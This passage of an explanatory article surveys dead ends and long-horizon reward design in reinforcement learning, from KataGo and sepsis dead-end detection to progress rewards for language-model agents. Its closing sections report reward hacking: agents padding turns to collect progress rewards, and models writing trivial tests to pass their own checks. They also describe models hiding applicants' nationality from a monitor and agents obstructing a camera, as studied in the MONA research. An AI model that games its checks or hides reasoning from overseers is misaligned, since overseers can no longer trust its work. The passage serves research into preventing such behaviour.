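It is less certain why the network learns the wrong judgement. Researchers first suspected convolution because it passes information mainly between neighbouring points, and all the programs then known to be vulnerable used it. The transformer's failure is evidence that convolution is not the sole cause. However, that transformer had much less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper one would do better.

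They suspect self-play instead. A program that practises against itself meets few rings, and its opponent misjudges them in the same way, so it seldom exploits the mistake. This explains why added examples helped, but not fully why KataGo remained vulnerable after nine rounds of training against ring attackers. Wu points to the enormous number of possible races, and Tseng and colleagues observed that changes in a ring's size, position or interior that barely matter to a human player could defeat the network again.

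## Learning to recognise dead ends from intensive-care records

Once KataGo had missed its last chance to save its ring, it was in a dead end, because the attacker could capture the ring with correct play whatever KataGo did. An agent fails at the point when it enters a dead end, so a later warning is useless, even if it comes long before anyone can see the failure.

Every state that follows a dead end is also a dead end. In MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, the computer scientist Taylor Killian compares this to driving down a dead-end road, where every foot after the wrong turn is part of the dead end.

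*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) used a learned value to keep agents away from dead ends as they explored. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) then looked for dead ends in the records of patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors can't experiment freely on these patients, and existing records contain too few alternative treatments to reveal the best one, so the researchers tried to learn which treatments to avoid.

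### Two values without discounting

The method uses two copies of the same decision problem. The states are the patient's possible conditions, the actions are treatments, and every case ends in death or recovery. One copy gives a reward of −1 for death, the other gives +1 for recovery, and both give 0 otherwise. Neither discounts later rewards.

In the death problem, every course of treatment that ends in death has a return of −1, however long it takes, and every course that ends in recovery has a return of 0. The expected return is therefore minus the probability of death, and the best future treatment is whatever makes that probability lowest. If Q_D(s, a) is the value of giving treatment a in state s and the best treatments afterwards, then

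Q_D(s, a) = −(the lowest achievable probability of death after a)

In a dead end, every treatment has a value of −1. Conversely, if even the best treatment has a value of −1, no plan offers any chance of survival, so the state is a dead end. With discounting, a dead end could have the same value as a survivable state. At γ = 0.99, a dead end in which death takes 100 steps would have a value of −0.37, the same as a state with a 37% risk of immediate death and no danger afterwards.

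In the recovery problem, the value Q_R(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If both values were exact, Q_R(s, a) would equal 1 + Q_D(s, a) and add no information. Because learned values contain errors, the researchers used Q_R as a check on Q_D and raised a flag only when both estimates indicated danger.

They also proposed a rule called treatment security. If a treatment leads directly to death or a dead end with probability at least λ, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, the policy should choose a treatment with an 80% risk at most 20% of the time.

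Nobody can read these risks directly from the records, but Q_D provides a safe substitute. The probability −Q_D(s, a) is the sum of three risks: death at the next step, a dead end at the next step, and death later on from a state that is still recoverable. It is therefore at least as large as the risk in the rule. A policy π obeys the rule if, for every treatment,

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

### A patient with three possible conditions

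Suppose that a patient's condition is early, fragile or doomed, and that doctors can give a gentle or an aggressive treatment.

| Condition | Treatment | What happens next | Q_D | Highest allowed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Gentle | 50% recover, 50% become fragile | −0.2 | 80% |
| Early | Aggressive | 70% recover, 30% become doomed | −0.3 | 70% |
| Fragile | Gentle | 60% recover, 30% become doomed, 10% die | −0.4 | 60% |
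| Fragile | Aggressive | 20% recover, 70% become doomed, 10% die | −0.8 | 20% |
| Doomed | Either | 50% stay doomed, 50% die | −1 | 0% |

A doomed patient's value v must satisfy v = 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5v, so v = −1 from the start, even though one doomed patient in eight is still alive after three steps.

For an early patient, neither treatment can cause death at the next step, and the aggressive one brings more immediate recoveries, so a one-step search would prefer it. The values favour the gentle treatment because half of the patients given the aggressive one become fragile. Even with the best treatment from then on, fragile patients have a 40% risk of death, which makes the overall risk 20%.

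This ranking depends on good treatment later. If doctors always treated fragile patients aggressively, the risk after a gentle start would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and the aggressive start would look safer. *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024) estimates this other kind of risk by averaging over what happened next in the records. It also counts only the final outcome and doesn't discount. Its estimates are suitable for predicting deaths under existing care, but they can make a good treatment look bad because of mistakes that followed it.

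The security rule can be impossible to follow. In the example, the limits on the two treatments for a fragile patient add up to only 80%, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 100%. With 25 treatments, this conflict arises only if their average risk is above 96%. Because the rule sets only upper limits, it would also allow doctors to choose the worse treatment for 70% of early patients.

### Flags before death

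Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 patients from one Boston hospital, 1,881 of whom died. The data run from 24 hours before the presumed start of sepsis to 48 hours after it, according to Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*. The researchers divided this period into four-hour steps and used 44 measurements and 25 treatments. Each treatment combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

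One neural network condensed each patient's measurements and past treatments into 64 numbers. Two other networks used Q-learning to learn Q_D and Q_R from these numbers. The researchers tested the networks on 2,942 patients whose records they had not used for training.

A treatment got a red flag if its Q_D was at most −0.25 and its Q_R at most 0.75. The limits for a yellow flag were −0.15 and 0.85. To judge a patient's condition, the researchers applied the same limits to the median Q_D and Q_R of the 25 treatments. The table shows the flags for patients' conditions, and includes only patients whose records went back far enough.

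| Hours before the last record | Died: red | Died: yellow | Survived: red | Survived: yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 9.7% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 15.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 17.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors, but most patients who died also had none, even four hours before death. Yellow flags came earlier and were much less reliable. If the 24-hour rates held for the whole test group, about 38 patients who died and 37 who survived would have had a yellow flag. Red flags lasting more than eight hours were a stronger sign of death, occurring in about a third of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors.

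A red flag is a much weaker condition than a dead end. In a dead end, all 25 treatments have a value of −1. A median of −0.25 requires only that 13 of them have an estimated risk of death of at least 25%, and the other 12 could be safe. The researchers used the median because the highest of 25 uncertain estimates is often too optimistic, and they chose the limits that best separated patients who died from survivors. They also trained the networks on extra examples of deaths, so the estimates aren't literal probabilities. Their theorem guarantees that some threshold separates dead ends from other states, but that threshold could be very close to −1.

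### Were better treatments available?

Twenty-four hours before the end of their records, 12.2% of the treatments given to patients who died had a red flag, compared with 0.6% of those given to survivors. The study shows only that the networks rated the flagged treatments as dangerous, although MIT News describes them as detrimental.

The researchers also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, in the hours around each patient's first flag. The two groups had similar estimated values and organ-failure scores before the flag, but diverged afterwards. Around the flag, the treatments doctors gave had clearly lower estimated values than the fifth best of the 25 options, even for survivors.

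This comparison is weak evidence that the other treatments would have worked better, because the estimates come from the same networks as the flags. Doctors also give higher doses to sicker patients. If the measurements don't fully capture how ill a patient is, a high dose can look harmful when it is only a sign of severe illness.

The values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag. Killian told MIT News that the model recognised a patient's decline almost eight hours before doctors did. But doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply at the same point, which suggests that doctors had already noticed the decline. The model's inputs also include past treatments, so the falling values may partly reflect the doctors' response.

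### Why a death does not prove that a state was hopeless

A dead end is a state in which every possible treatment fails, but each patient's record contains only one course of treatment. Researchers can compare similar patients, but only for treatments that doctors gave. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, the learned policy for dosing a sedative differed so much from doctors' practice that records of 2,531 patients provided only as much information about it as 3 patients would have. The 25 treatments in the sepsis study also don't include surgery or a change of antibiotic, either of which might save a patient whom no dose of fluid or vasopressor could help.

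Many deaths in intensive care also follow a decision to stop treatment. *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* cites a French study in which doctors had withheld or withdrawn treatment from 52% of the patients who died. If doctors withdraw life support from every patient in a certain condition because they consider it hopeless, all these patients die and the estimated value of the condition approaches −1, even if some could have recovered. The sepsis model has no separate action for withdrawing life support, so it can't attribute these deaths to that decision.

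*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* calls such a prognosis a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its example is a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect severe brain damage and stop treatment with his family's agreement. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

Such mistakes may be common. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 experts reviewed 1,431 patients who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. The experts believed that 913 of these patients (63.8%) could have had a chance of recovery. Nobody can check these opinions either, but they make it unsafe to treat each death as proof that the patient could not have recovered.

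Fatemi and colleagues report that doctors' and nurses' notes confirm the existence of dead ends, and they print notes on three patients who died. All three patients' notes mention a plan to give only comfort care, or a discussion of doing so. This is evidence that the staff or family were losing hope, but it doesn't show whether further treatment would have failed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the method at another hospital or ask doctors to assess its advice, and they warn against treating a red flag as a certain dead end.

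### Earlier warnings and new uses

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give earlier warnings. Their method, DistDeD, learns the whole distribution of returns and uses the average of the worst part, such as the worst 10%. It also adds a training penalty that lowers the values of treatments the data don't support.

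They tested both methods on newer records of 6,188 patients, 836 of whom died. DistDeD raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average than the other method. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the method perfectly separates patients who died from survivors.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.66 |
| With the training penalty | 0.77 |
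| With the distribution of returns | 0.77 |
| With both (DistDeD) | 0.79 |

The earlier flags come partly from greater caution. Flags also came earlier for survivors. In the death problem, every return is either −1 or 0. If the risk of death is p, the exact average over the worst 10% of outcomes is −10p, or −1 once p reaches 10%. A patient with a 10% risk would therefore get the same value as one in a dead end. This rescaling can't improve the ranking of patients by risk, so the higher AUC must come from more accurate learning. Killian and colleagues do not claim that the flagged treatments caused the deaths.

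*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) extends the approach to drugs that treat sepsis but can damage the kidneys. Its model estimates the risks of eight outcomes, with an AUC of 0.852 for death in intensive care and 0.923 for dialysis. These figures measure how well the model predicts outcomes, and patients might do no better if doctors followed its advice.

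In a simulator, an agent can test whether a state is hopeless by trying to escape from it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate policy only to avoid failure. It gives failure a penalty of 1 and assumes that failure follows within H steps of entering a dead end. Under the safest policy, a safe state then has a discounted penalty of 0, and a dead end has one of at least γ^(H−1), which is 0.135 if γ is 0.9 and H is 20.

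An earlier method estimated danger from the policy the agent was using for its main task, so it could label a recoverable state a dead end if that policy had not yet learned to escape it. The new method lets the agent explore more. But the gap between 0 and 0.135 exists only if every safe state has an action that is certain to lead to another safe state, which isn't true for the fragile patient.

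### A state that costs more than a dead end

A simpler approach is to give the agent a fixed penalty for entering a dead end. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) describe a planner that tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost and receives a penalty D if it enters a dead end. They found that this approach leads to a paradox when the agent's actions also have costs.

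Suppose that a state has only one action, which reaches the goal with probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. If the action costs ε(D + 1), the expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the action's cost of 10.1 and the expected penalty of 90 add up to 100.1, which is more than the dead end's cost of 100. A planner would therefore choose certain failure over a state with a 10% chance of success.

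Kolobov and colleagues say that a larger penalty can't resolve the paradox. That holds in their example because the action's cost rises with D. If the action always cost 10.1, a penalty of 200 would make the total 190.1, less than the cost of the dead end. So no single penalty works in every task, but a large enough penalty works in any given task with finitely many states and finite costs.

Their remedy is to let the agent give up and take a penalty of D whenever the expected cost of continuing is D or more. No state can then have a higher expected cost than a dead end. This makes sense if failure has a price, such as the price of a ticket to a missed concert. For a climb in which people could die, they propose maximising the probability of reaching the goal and comparing costs only between plans that are equally likely to reach it.

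The sepsis method avoids the paradox because the only penalty in its death problem is for death, so a state with any chance of survival has a value above −1. But the value doesn't account for pain, side effects or expense, so it can't be used to judge whether a small chance of survival justifies a harsh treatment.

### Subtracting a learned danger signal

A penalty for a catastrophe may also stop working as an agent learns. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this problem in agents that use Q-learning with a neural network (*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, 2016). Once such an agent avoids a catastrophe, new examples become rare and old ones drop out of its training data. The network can then forget the danger, and the agent repeats the mistake. Increasing the penalty doesn't help if the examples that contain it are gone.

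Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps:

1. After each catastrophe, the program stores roughly the last k states in a permanent list of dangerous states. It stores earlier states, and those from safe periods, in a separate list.
2. It trains the second network on equal numbers of examples from both lists, so dangerous states remain in the training data however rare they become.
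3. When the agent enters a state s′, the program subtracts λF(s′) from the Q-learning target, where F is the estimated probability and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In one test, a player on a hill earned more reward for standing higher up but could fall off the edge. An ordinary agent learned to stay safe but later began to move uphill regardless of its position. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Giving the ordinary agent more practice on stored catastrophes did not help.

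Results varied across three Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear brought higher scores and fewer deaths. In Freeway, the ordinary agent never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to play. In Seaquest, the score rose but the death rate stayed about the same.

This penalty isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, the average reward per step falls by at most λε. With the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. On the hill, λ was 40, so ε must be below 0.025 for the bound to be less than 1, the largest possible reward per step.

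The choice of k also matters. In a pole-balancing task, the researchers first tried a small k, and some agents kept failing. In those runs, the second network detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Setting k = 20, which included states from which the agent could still recover, worked better.

Intrinsic fear measures how soon a catastrophe is likely, not whether the agent can still avoid it. If a fall lasts 20 steps and k is 5, the program stores about the first 15 states of the fall as safe, although all of them are dead ends. Q-learning can still carry the penalty back to the move that caused the fall, but the second network gives no warning there. If k were 25, the network would also learn to penalise the last few states before the fall, where a different move could prevent it.

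## Language-model agents that search ahead or are paid for progress

A language-model agent can also make an early choice that ruins the result many steps later. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, describe how such an agent plans a trip. The model receives a request, writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a flight search. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes an itinerary. The successful runs they collected from a strong model contained 9.2 tool calls on average.

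The TravelPlanner test counts an itinerary as a success only if it meets every requirement, including budget, personal preferences and common sense. An itinerary with one expensive hotel, chosen at the third step, can therefore score zero, the same as one full of invented flights.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the same task several times and compares the results. Attempt i, with reward R_i, gets the advantage

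(R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. The good steps in a failed attempt therefore become less likely along with the bad ones, and an attempt that nearly succeeded gets the same advantage as one that achieved nothing.

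If all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, this happens with probability (1 − p)^8. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, give this probability as 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%.

An agent can make up for this weak signal by simulating the consequences before it acts, or its designers can reward partial progress during training.

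### Tempting first steps

A language model usually picks a next step that looks plausible. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as choosing the action with the highest step-wise score and prove that this rule can be arbitrarily bad.

Suppose that action A has a higher score than action B and that neither brings an immediate reward. Nothing follows A, but the step after B brings a reward of M. The agent takes A and gets nothing, however large M is. Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring partial paths, can fail in the same way. If it keeps five paths and there are six tempting actions, the good one drops out at the first step. A search that counts two rewards finds M. (The paper calls this one-step lookahead because it simulates one step after the candidate action.)

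The proof uses a task designed to make the scores misleading. If the scores were the true long-run values of the actions, choosing the highest-scoring action at each step would be optimal. So in practice, the performance of step-wise choice depends on how much the model's scores already reflect later consequences.

Wang and colleagues also derive a bound for deeper searches. Let a task last T steps, let the search count H rewards, and let R be the largest reward any step can bring. The task is a row of forks, each followed by a stretch of H + 1 steps without further choices. At the end of each stretch, the good branch pays R and the other pays nothing, and both lead to the next fork. The search finds no difference between the branches, so the misleading step-wise score breaks the tie. The agent loses at least

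R × ⌊(T − 1)/(H + 1)⌋

where the brackets round down. In a task of 31 steps, a search that counts 5 rewards misses 5 payments, and one that counts 9 misses 3.

The figure for each search depth comes from a different task. In the task designed to make a 5-step search fail, a 6-step search would collect every reward. The loss can also be much larger than the bound. If the first choice alone decides whether every step beyond the search depth gives a reward of R, the agent loses R × (T − H), or 26 rewards in the example. The coin problem has this form.

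### What FLARE adds

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, FLARE, is a Monte Carlo tree search in which a language model does much of the work:

1. At each state, the model proposes a limited number of actions.
2. A selection rule close to UCT's decides which of them to simulate, and each simulation runs for three steps.
3. The model compares the simulated paths with one another and scores them. If a path closely resembles an earlier one, the program reuses the earlier score.
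4. As in UCT, the agent takes the first action with the highest average score and then plans again.

The main tests used knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The agent answered a question by following links, and every graph contained a path to the answer. The researchers also built traps, which were first steps that had a high step-wise score but led to a poor part of the graph.

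| Method | First steps into a trap | Average position of first error | Recovery after first error | Accuracy on complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Shallow lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Because the traps were steps with high scores, methods that choose by score were bound to do badly in the first column. Beam search entered more traps than single-step choice but still answered more questions, probably because its other paths let it recover more often. All the methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct step, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

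The advantage of search was much smaller in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An ordinary prompted agent succeeded in 61.3% of the tasks and the same agent with FLARE in 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but did not run a tree search, reached 77.4%. As with MuZero, training can store much of the foresight in the network's weights. Search also requires a way to try actions without consequences, and an agent can't undo sending an email or making a payment.

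The models in the knowledge-graph tests, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024. Agents of late 2026 do far longer tasks. Hu and colleagues report results for Terminal-Bench, a series of tests of agents working at the command line. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 87.4% of attempts on version 2.1. Claude Opus 5 scored 53% and 52% respectively on selected tasks from versions 3.0 and 4.0, which take an expert about eight hours each. On the computing and mathematics tasks of a harder test, Agents' Last Exam, each model succeeded in 28% of attempts. The FLARE experiments don't show how often such models fall into traps, or how much they would gain from a search.

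### Partial credit from an answer key

To reward progress, a program must be able to measure it. The 1,170 training tasks in Hu and colleagues' collection, TEV-Gym, are built from finished solutions. For one task, a program generates the complete, correct records of a retail business, writes them to files, then damages the files and records the damage. The agent must repair the data and build a database from it. Because the program has the correct records, it can check the agent's work after every turn.

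The progress measure Φ runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted sum of checkpoints. A checkpoint earns no more credit than the least complete of the steps it depends on. An attempt's total reward is

1 if the final work passes, plus 0.25 × Φ(final state)

In one group of eight attempts, five ran out of room in the model's context, two submitted an incomplete database, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. All eight would have scored zero if the reward had counted only passing, but the progress term separates them.

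The turn-by-turn rewards are changes in Φ, as in potential-based shaping. Such shaping keeps the best policy unchanged only if the potential is zero at the end of an attempt, a rule Hu and colleagues deliberately break. If they followed it, the shaping rewards would add up to the same amount in every attempt. All failed attempts would again have equal totals, and GRPO would have no differences between them to learn from.

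In a group where every attempt fails, the weight of 0.25 does not weaken the incentive to make progress, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that two of eight failed attempts reach 80% and 20% progress and the others reach none. The rewards are 0.2, 0.05 and 0, and the advantages are 2.56, 0.28 and −0.47. Any other positive weight would give the same advantages.

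The researchers compared rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model. Its average score on the computing and mathematics tasks of Agents' Last Exam was 0.25 before training, 0.25 after training with the pass-or-fail reward, and 0.29 with the progress reward. Given five tries per task, it fully solved 11% of the tasks with the progress reward and 6% without it. These percentages are consistent with 2 and 1 tasks out of 18, a difference of one task.

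The larger models also improved on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks. The 27-billion-parameter model went from 4% to 10%, and the 320-billion-parameter model went from 29% to 37%. The share of these tasks that the 320-billion-parameter model solved at least once in five tries did not change, so training mainly made it more reliable at tasks it could already do.

### Points along a known solution

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) measure progress against one reference solution per problem. They divide each solution into points, such as the intermediate results of a calculation, and reward each segment of the model's reasoning for the number of new points it reaches.

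A model that finds a shorter route to the answer might miss some of the points. If its reward were just the number of points reached, it could earn less than a model that reached most of them but never found the answer. Fu and colleagues therefore treat a point as reached once the model has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct answer earns credit for all the points, whatever the route.

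They prove that this reward has the same best policies as rewarding only the answer, provided some policy always reaches the answer. No policy can get more than the full number of points, and a policy gets all of them every time only if it always finds the answer.

The TEV reward keeps the same best policies under the same condition, because only a passing attempt earns the maximum of 1.25. The two designs differ in how much they distort the agent's choice when success is uncertain. Suppose an agent can either make 90% of the progress and certainly fail, or take a gamble that succeeds completely with probability p and otherwise makes no progress. If only success is rewarded, the gamble has the higher expected reward at any p above zero. Under the TEV reward, p must be above 18%, since 0.9 × 0.25 is 18% of 1.25. Under point matching with ten equally valued points, p must be above 90%.

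Partial credit helps more as tasks get longer. A model that solves each subproblem with probability 0.8 solves 8 in a row 17% of the time and 24 in a row only 0.5% of the time. Fu and colleagues prove that when only the final answer is rewarded, the signal-to-noise ratio in training falls exponentially with the number of subproblems. With a reward for each turn, and under certain conditions, the ratio falls no faster than 1 over the logarithm of that number.

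They tested this on generated mathematics problems, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The columns give the number of links between the known quantities and the answer.

| Reward | 8 links | 16 links | 24 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, added up over the attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
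| Points, for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding each segment did slightly worse than rewarding only the answer on the shortest problems, but it was the only reward in the table that clearly helped on the longest ones. Rewarding logically correct segments worked poorly throughout, because a segment can be correct without making progress toward the answer.

The gains on competition mathematics were smaller and mixed. A model trained with point matching solved 37.9% of one set of problems, compared with 35.4% for one trained with ordinary GRPO. On another set it did worse, solving 53.5% compared with 56.0% for GRPO.

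### Subgoals for websites and marks for travel plans

Most tasks come without an answer key or a reference solution. For agents that use websites, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a larger language model write the subgoals. Their training method, MiRA, checks when an agent completes each one and spreads the credit evenly over the steps in between. A second network learns to predict this progress P, and the program adds to the reward

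α [ P(next state) − P(current state) ]

where α sets the size of the bonus.

The paper states that its method relaxes the conditions of the shaping theorem, but also that the bonus does not bias the best policy, because a separate value function predicts only real success. Using a separate value function does not rule out bias, because the bonus still goes directly into the advantages that train the agent. A failed attempt can therefore keep credit for the progress that the network predicts at the end.

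The subgoals were a useful but imperfect guide. Agents that completed all of them had done the task 79% of the time, and 40% of successful runs skipped at least one. A model with 12 billion parameters succeeded in 43.0% of the web tasks after MiRA training, compared with 35.1% after training with WebRL, the best earlier method on the same model. The full gain from 6.4% before training includes the effect of ordinary training on demonstrations, which alone raised the success rate to 30.9%.

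Subgoals also helped without any training. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 23.0% to 32.1% when it checked its progress against a list of subgoals as it worked.

Wu and colleagues' TravelPlanner study compares rewards more directly because it used the same models and data for each. All the rewards came at the end of an attempt. The "dense" reward gave partial credit for each requirement the itinerary met, plus a bonus for meeting all of them. The staged reward began with partial credit and shifted during training to rewarding only complete success, which was the original objective.

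| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after demonstrations only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Partial marks | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, that larger ones do better with partial credit, and that rewarding success alone is never best. The evidence for the last claim is weak. With 1,000 test tasks, differences of up to about four points could be due to chance, and rewarding success alone came within that margin of the best reward at every model size.

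It probably did well because the models already succeeded sometimes. If all tasks were equally hard, 44% of groups of eight would contain at least one success at a success rate of 6.9%, and 83% would at a rate of 19.7%. When the researchers trained the middle model only on hard requests, where successes were rare, its success rate fell from 49.9% to 25.9%, even with the staged reward.

Training with partial marks reduced performance outside travel planning. On a set of question-answering tests, the largest model's average accuracy fell from 41.9% before reinforcement learning to 36.7% afterward. When the reward gave marks only for meeting whole groups of requirements, its average accuracy after training was 42.9%.

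### When the agent pursues the progress signal

An agent rewarded for progress may learn to collect the rewards without finishing the task, as the simulated bicycle did when it rode in circles. Hu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when, in one version of their training, they rewarded the agent at every turn with the value of Φ instead of the change in Φ. An agent that had made good progress could then collect more reward by taking more turns. The agent's attempts grew longer, and it more often ran out of context before submitting.

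Rewarding only changes in measured progress closes this loophole, as it would have for the bicycle, but the protection is only as good as the progress measure. Each TEV task had to pass a check in which 14 attempts to trick the scorer earned nothing. The researchers also kept the code that measures progress separate from the code that decides whether the work passes, so that a mistake in one would not carry over to the other. Such checks are much easier when there is an exact answer key than when a language model judges a website visit.

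Fu and colleagues found another kind of shortcut when they trained two copies of a model on problems it had never solved in 16 attempts before training. One copy could use up to 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, and the other up to 8,000. The 8,000-token copy learned to guess the answer early and stop reasoning. The 4,000-token copy never had enough room to find an answer, so it learned only from the points it earned for partial progress. When both later had 16,000 tokens, the copy trained with 4,000 did better.

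The researchers attribute the guessing to pressure to finish within the limit. Rewarding only the answer could create the same pressure. Point matching doesn't remove it, because a lucky guess earns credit for every point. With the smaller limit, no attempt could succeed, so the condition for keeping the best policy did not hold. Partial credit was useful there because it rewarded the model for something other than success.

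Designers might instead reward good habits, such as checking work before submitting it. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove with a small example that this can change the best policy. An agent chooses once between submitting, which gives a good result and a task reward of 1, and checking, which gives a bad result and a task reward of 0. Any bonus above 1 for checking, such as 1.5, makes checking the best policy even though the agent then fails the task.

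A smaller bonus can still lead the agent to waste effort if it can collect the bonus repeatedly. If checking does no harm and earns 0.1 each time, and an attempt can last 20 steps, the best policy is to check 19 times before submitting.

Yi and Song instead trained a controller on the final task score. The controller decides when a language model should look something up, draft, check, revise or submit. It learned from recorded runs, giving more weight to those that scored above the average for their task. Across six kinds of task, the number of runs with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. Requiring a check every time changed the average score by between −2.3 and +0.3 points, so the benefit of checking apparently depends on when the agent does it.

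The rise in checking may not show that the habit emerges without a bonus, because in the coding tasks, where checks became most common, the score itself gave some credit for testing and checking. Checking also can't fully explain the largest improvement, 18.2 points on a customer-service test. Only 17.2% of the runs there contained a check, so turning every one of those from a complete failure into a complete success would have added at most 17.2 points. In research tasks, the controller became more likely to submit too early, and the average score barely changed.

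### Training for one step and leaving foresight to an overseer

The progress rewards above help an agent learn how its early actions affect later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately prevent this learning because they are concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by following a plan its designers would not want. Over several steps, an agent might disable the checks on its later work, and people may not understand the plan well enough to object.

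MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It trains the agent to maximise only the immediate reward plus an approval reward at each step, as if the discount factor were zero. An overseer sets the approval reward by judging how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a language model or a fixed rule, and may take a long time to decide, but must not use what actually happened after the action.

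In the main experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step earned a reward if the tests were correct, even if they covered little of the problem. Suppose that correct tests earn a reward of 1, and that the code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the code | Total in ordinary training | First step with an approval of 0.2 for thorough tests |
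|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA doesn't use the reward for the code to train how the model writes tests, so a small approval reward for thorough tests is enough to favour them. If the overseer based its approval on how well the code later scored, trivial tests would regain their advantage. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed experimentally that multi-step reward hacking can reappear when approval depends on outcomes.

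Ten copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash were trained with ordinary training and ten with MONA. The models given ordinary training wrote tests that were correct but trivial to pass, for example because every test had the same answer. They earned a high measured reward, but their code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The models trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote much better code.

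Two other experiments gave similar results. In one, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor looked for mentions of nationality in its notes. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes and use it in the decision, but training with MONA did not. In the other, an agent in a small grid world could score twice with its blocks by obstructing a camera. Ordinary training taught the agent to do this, while the MONA agent scored once as intended.

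According to a theorem in the paper, an agent in ordinary training can gain by influencing any later state or reward, whereas a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It can therefore still benefit from misleading the overseer about its current action. MONA also can't prevent undesired behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

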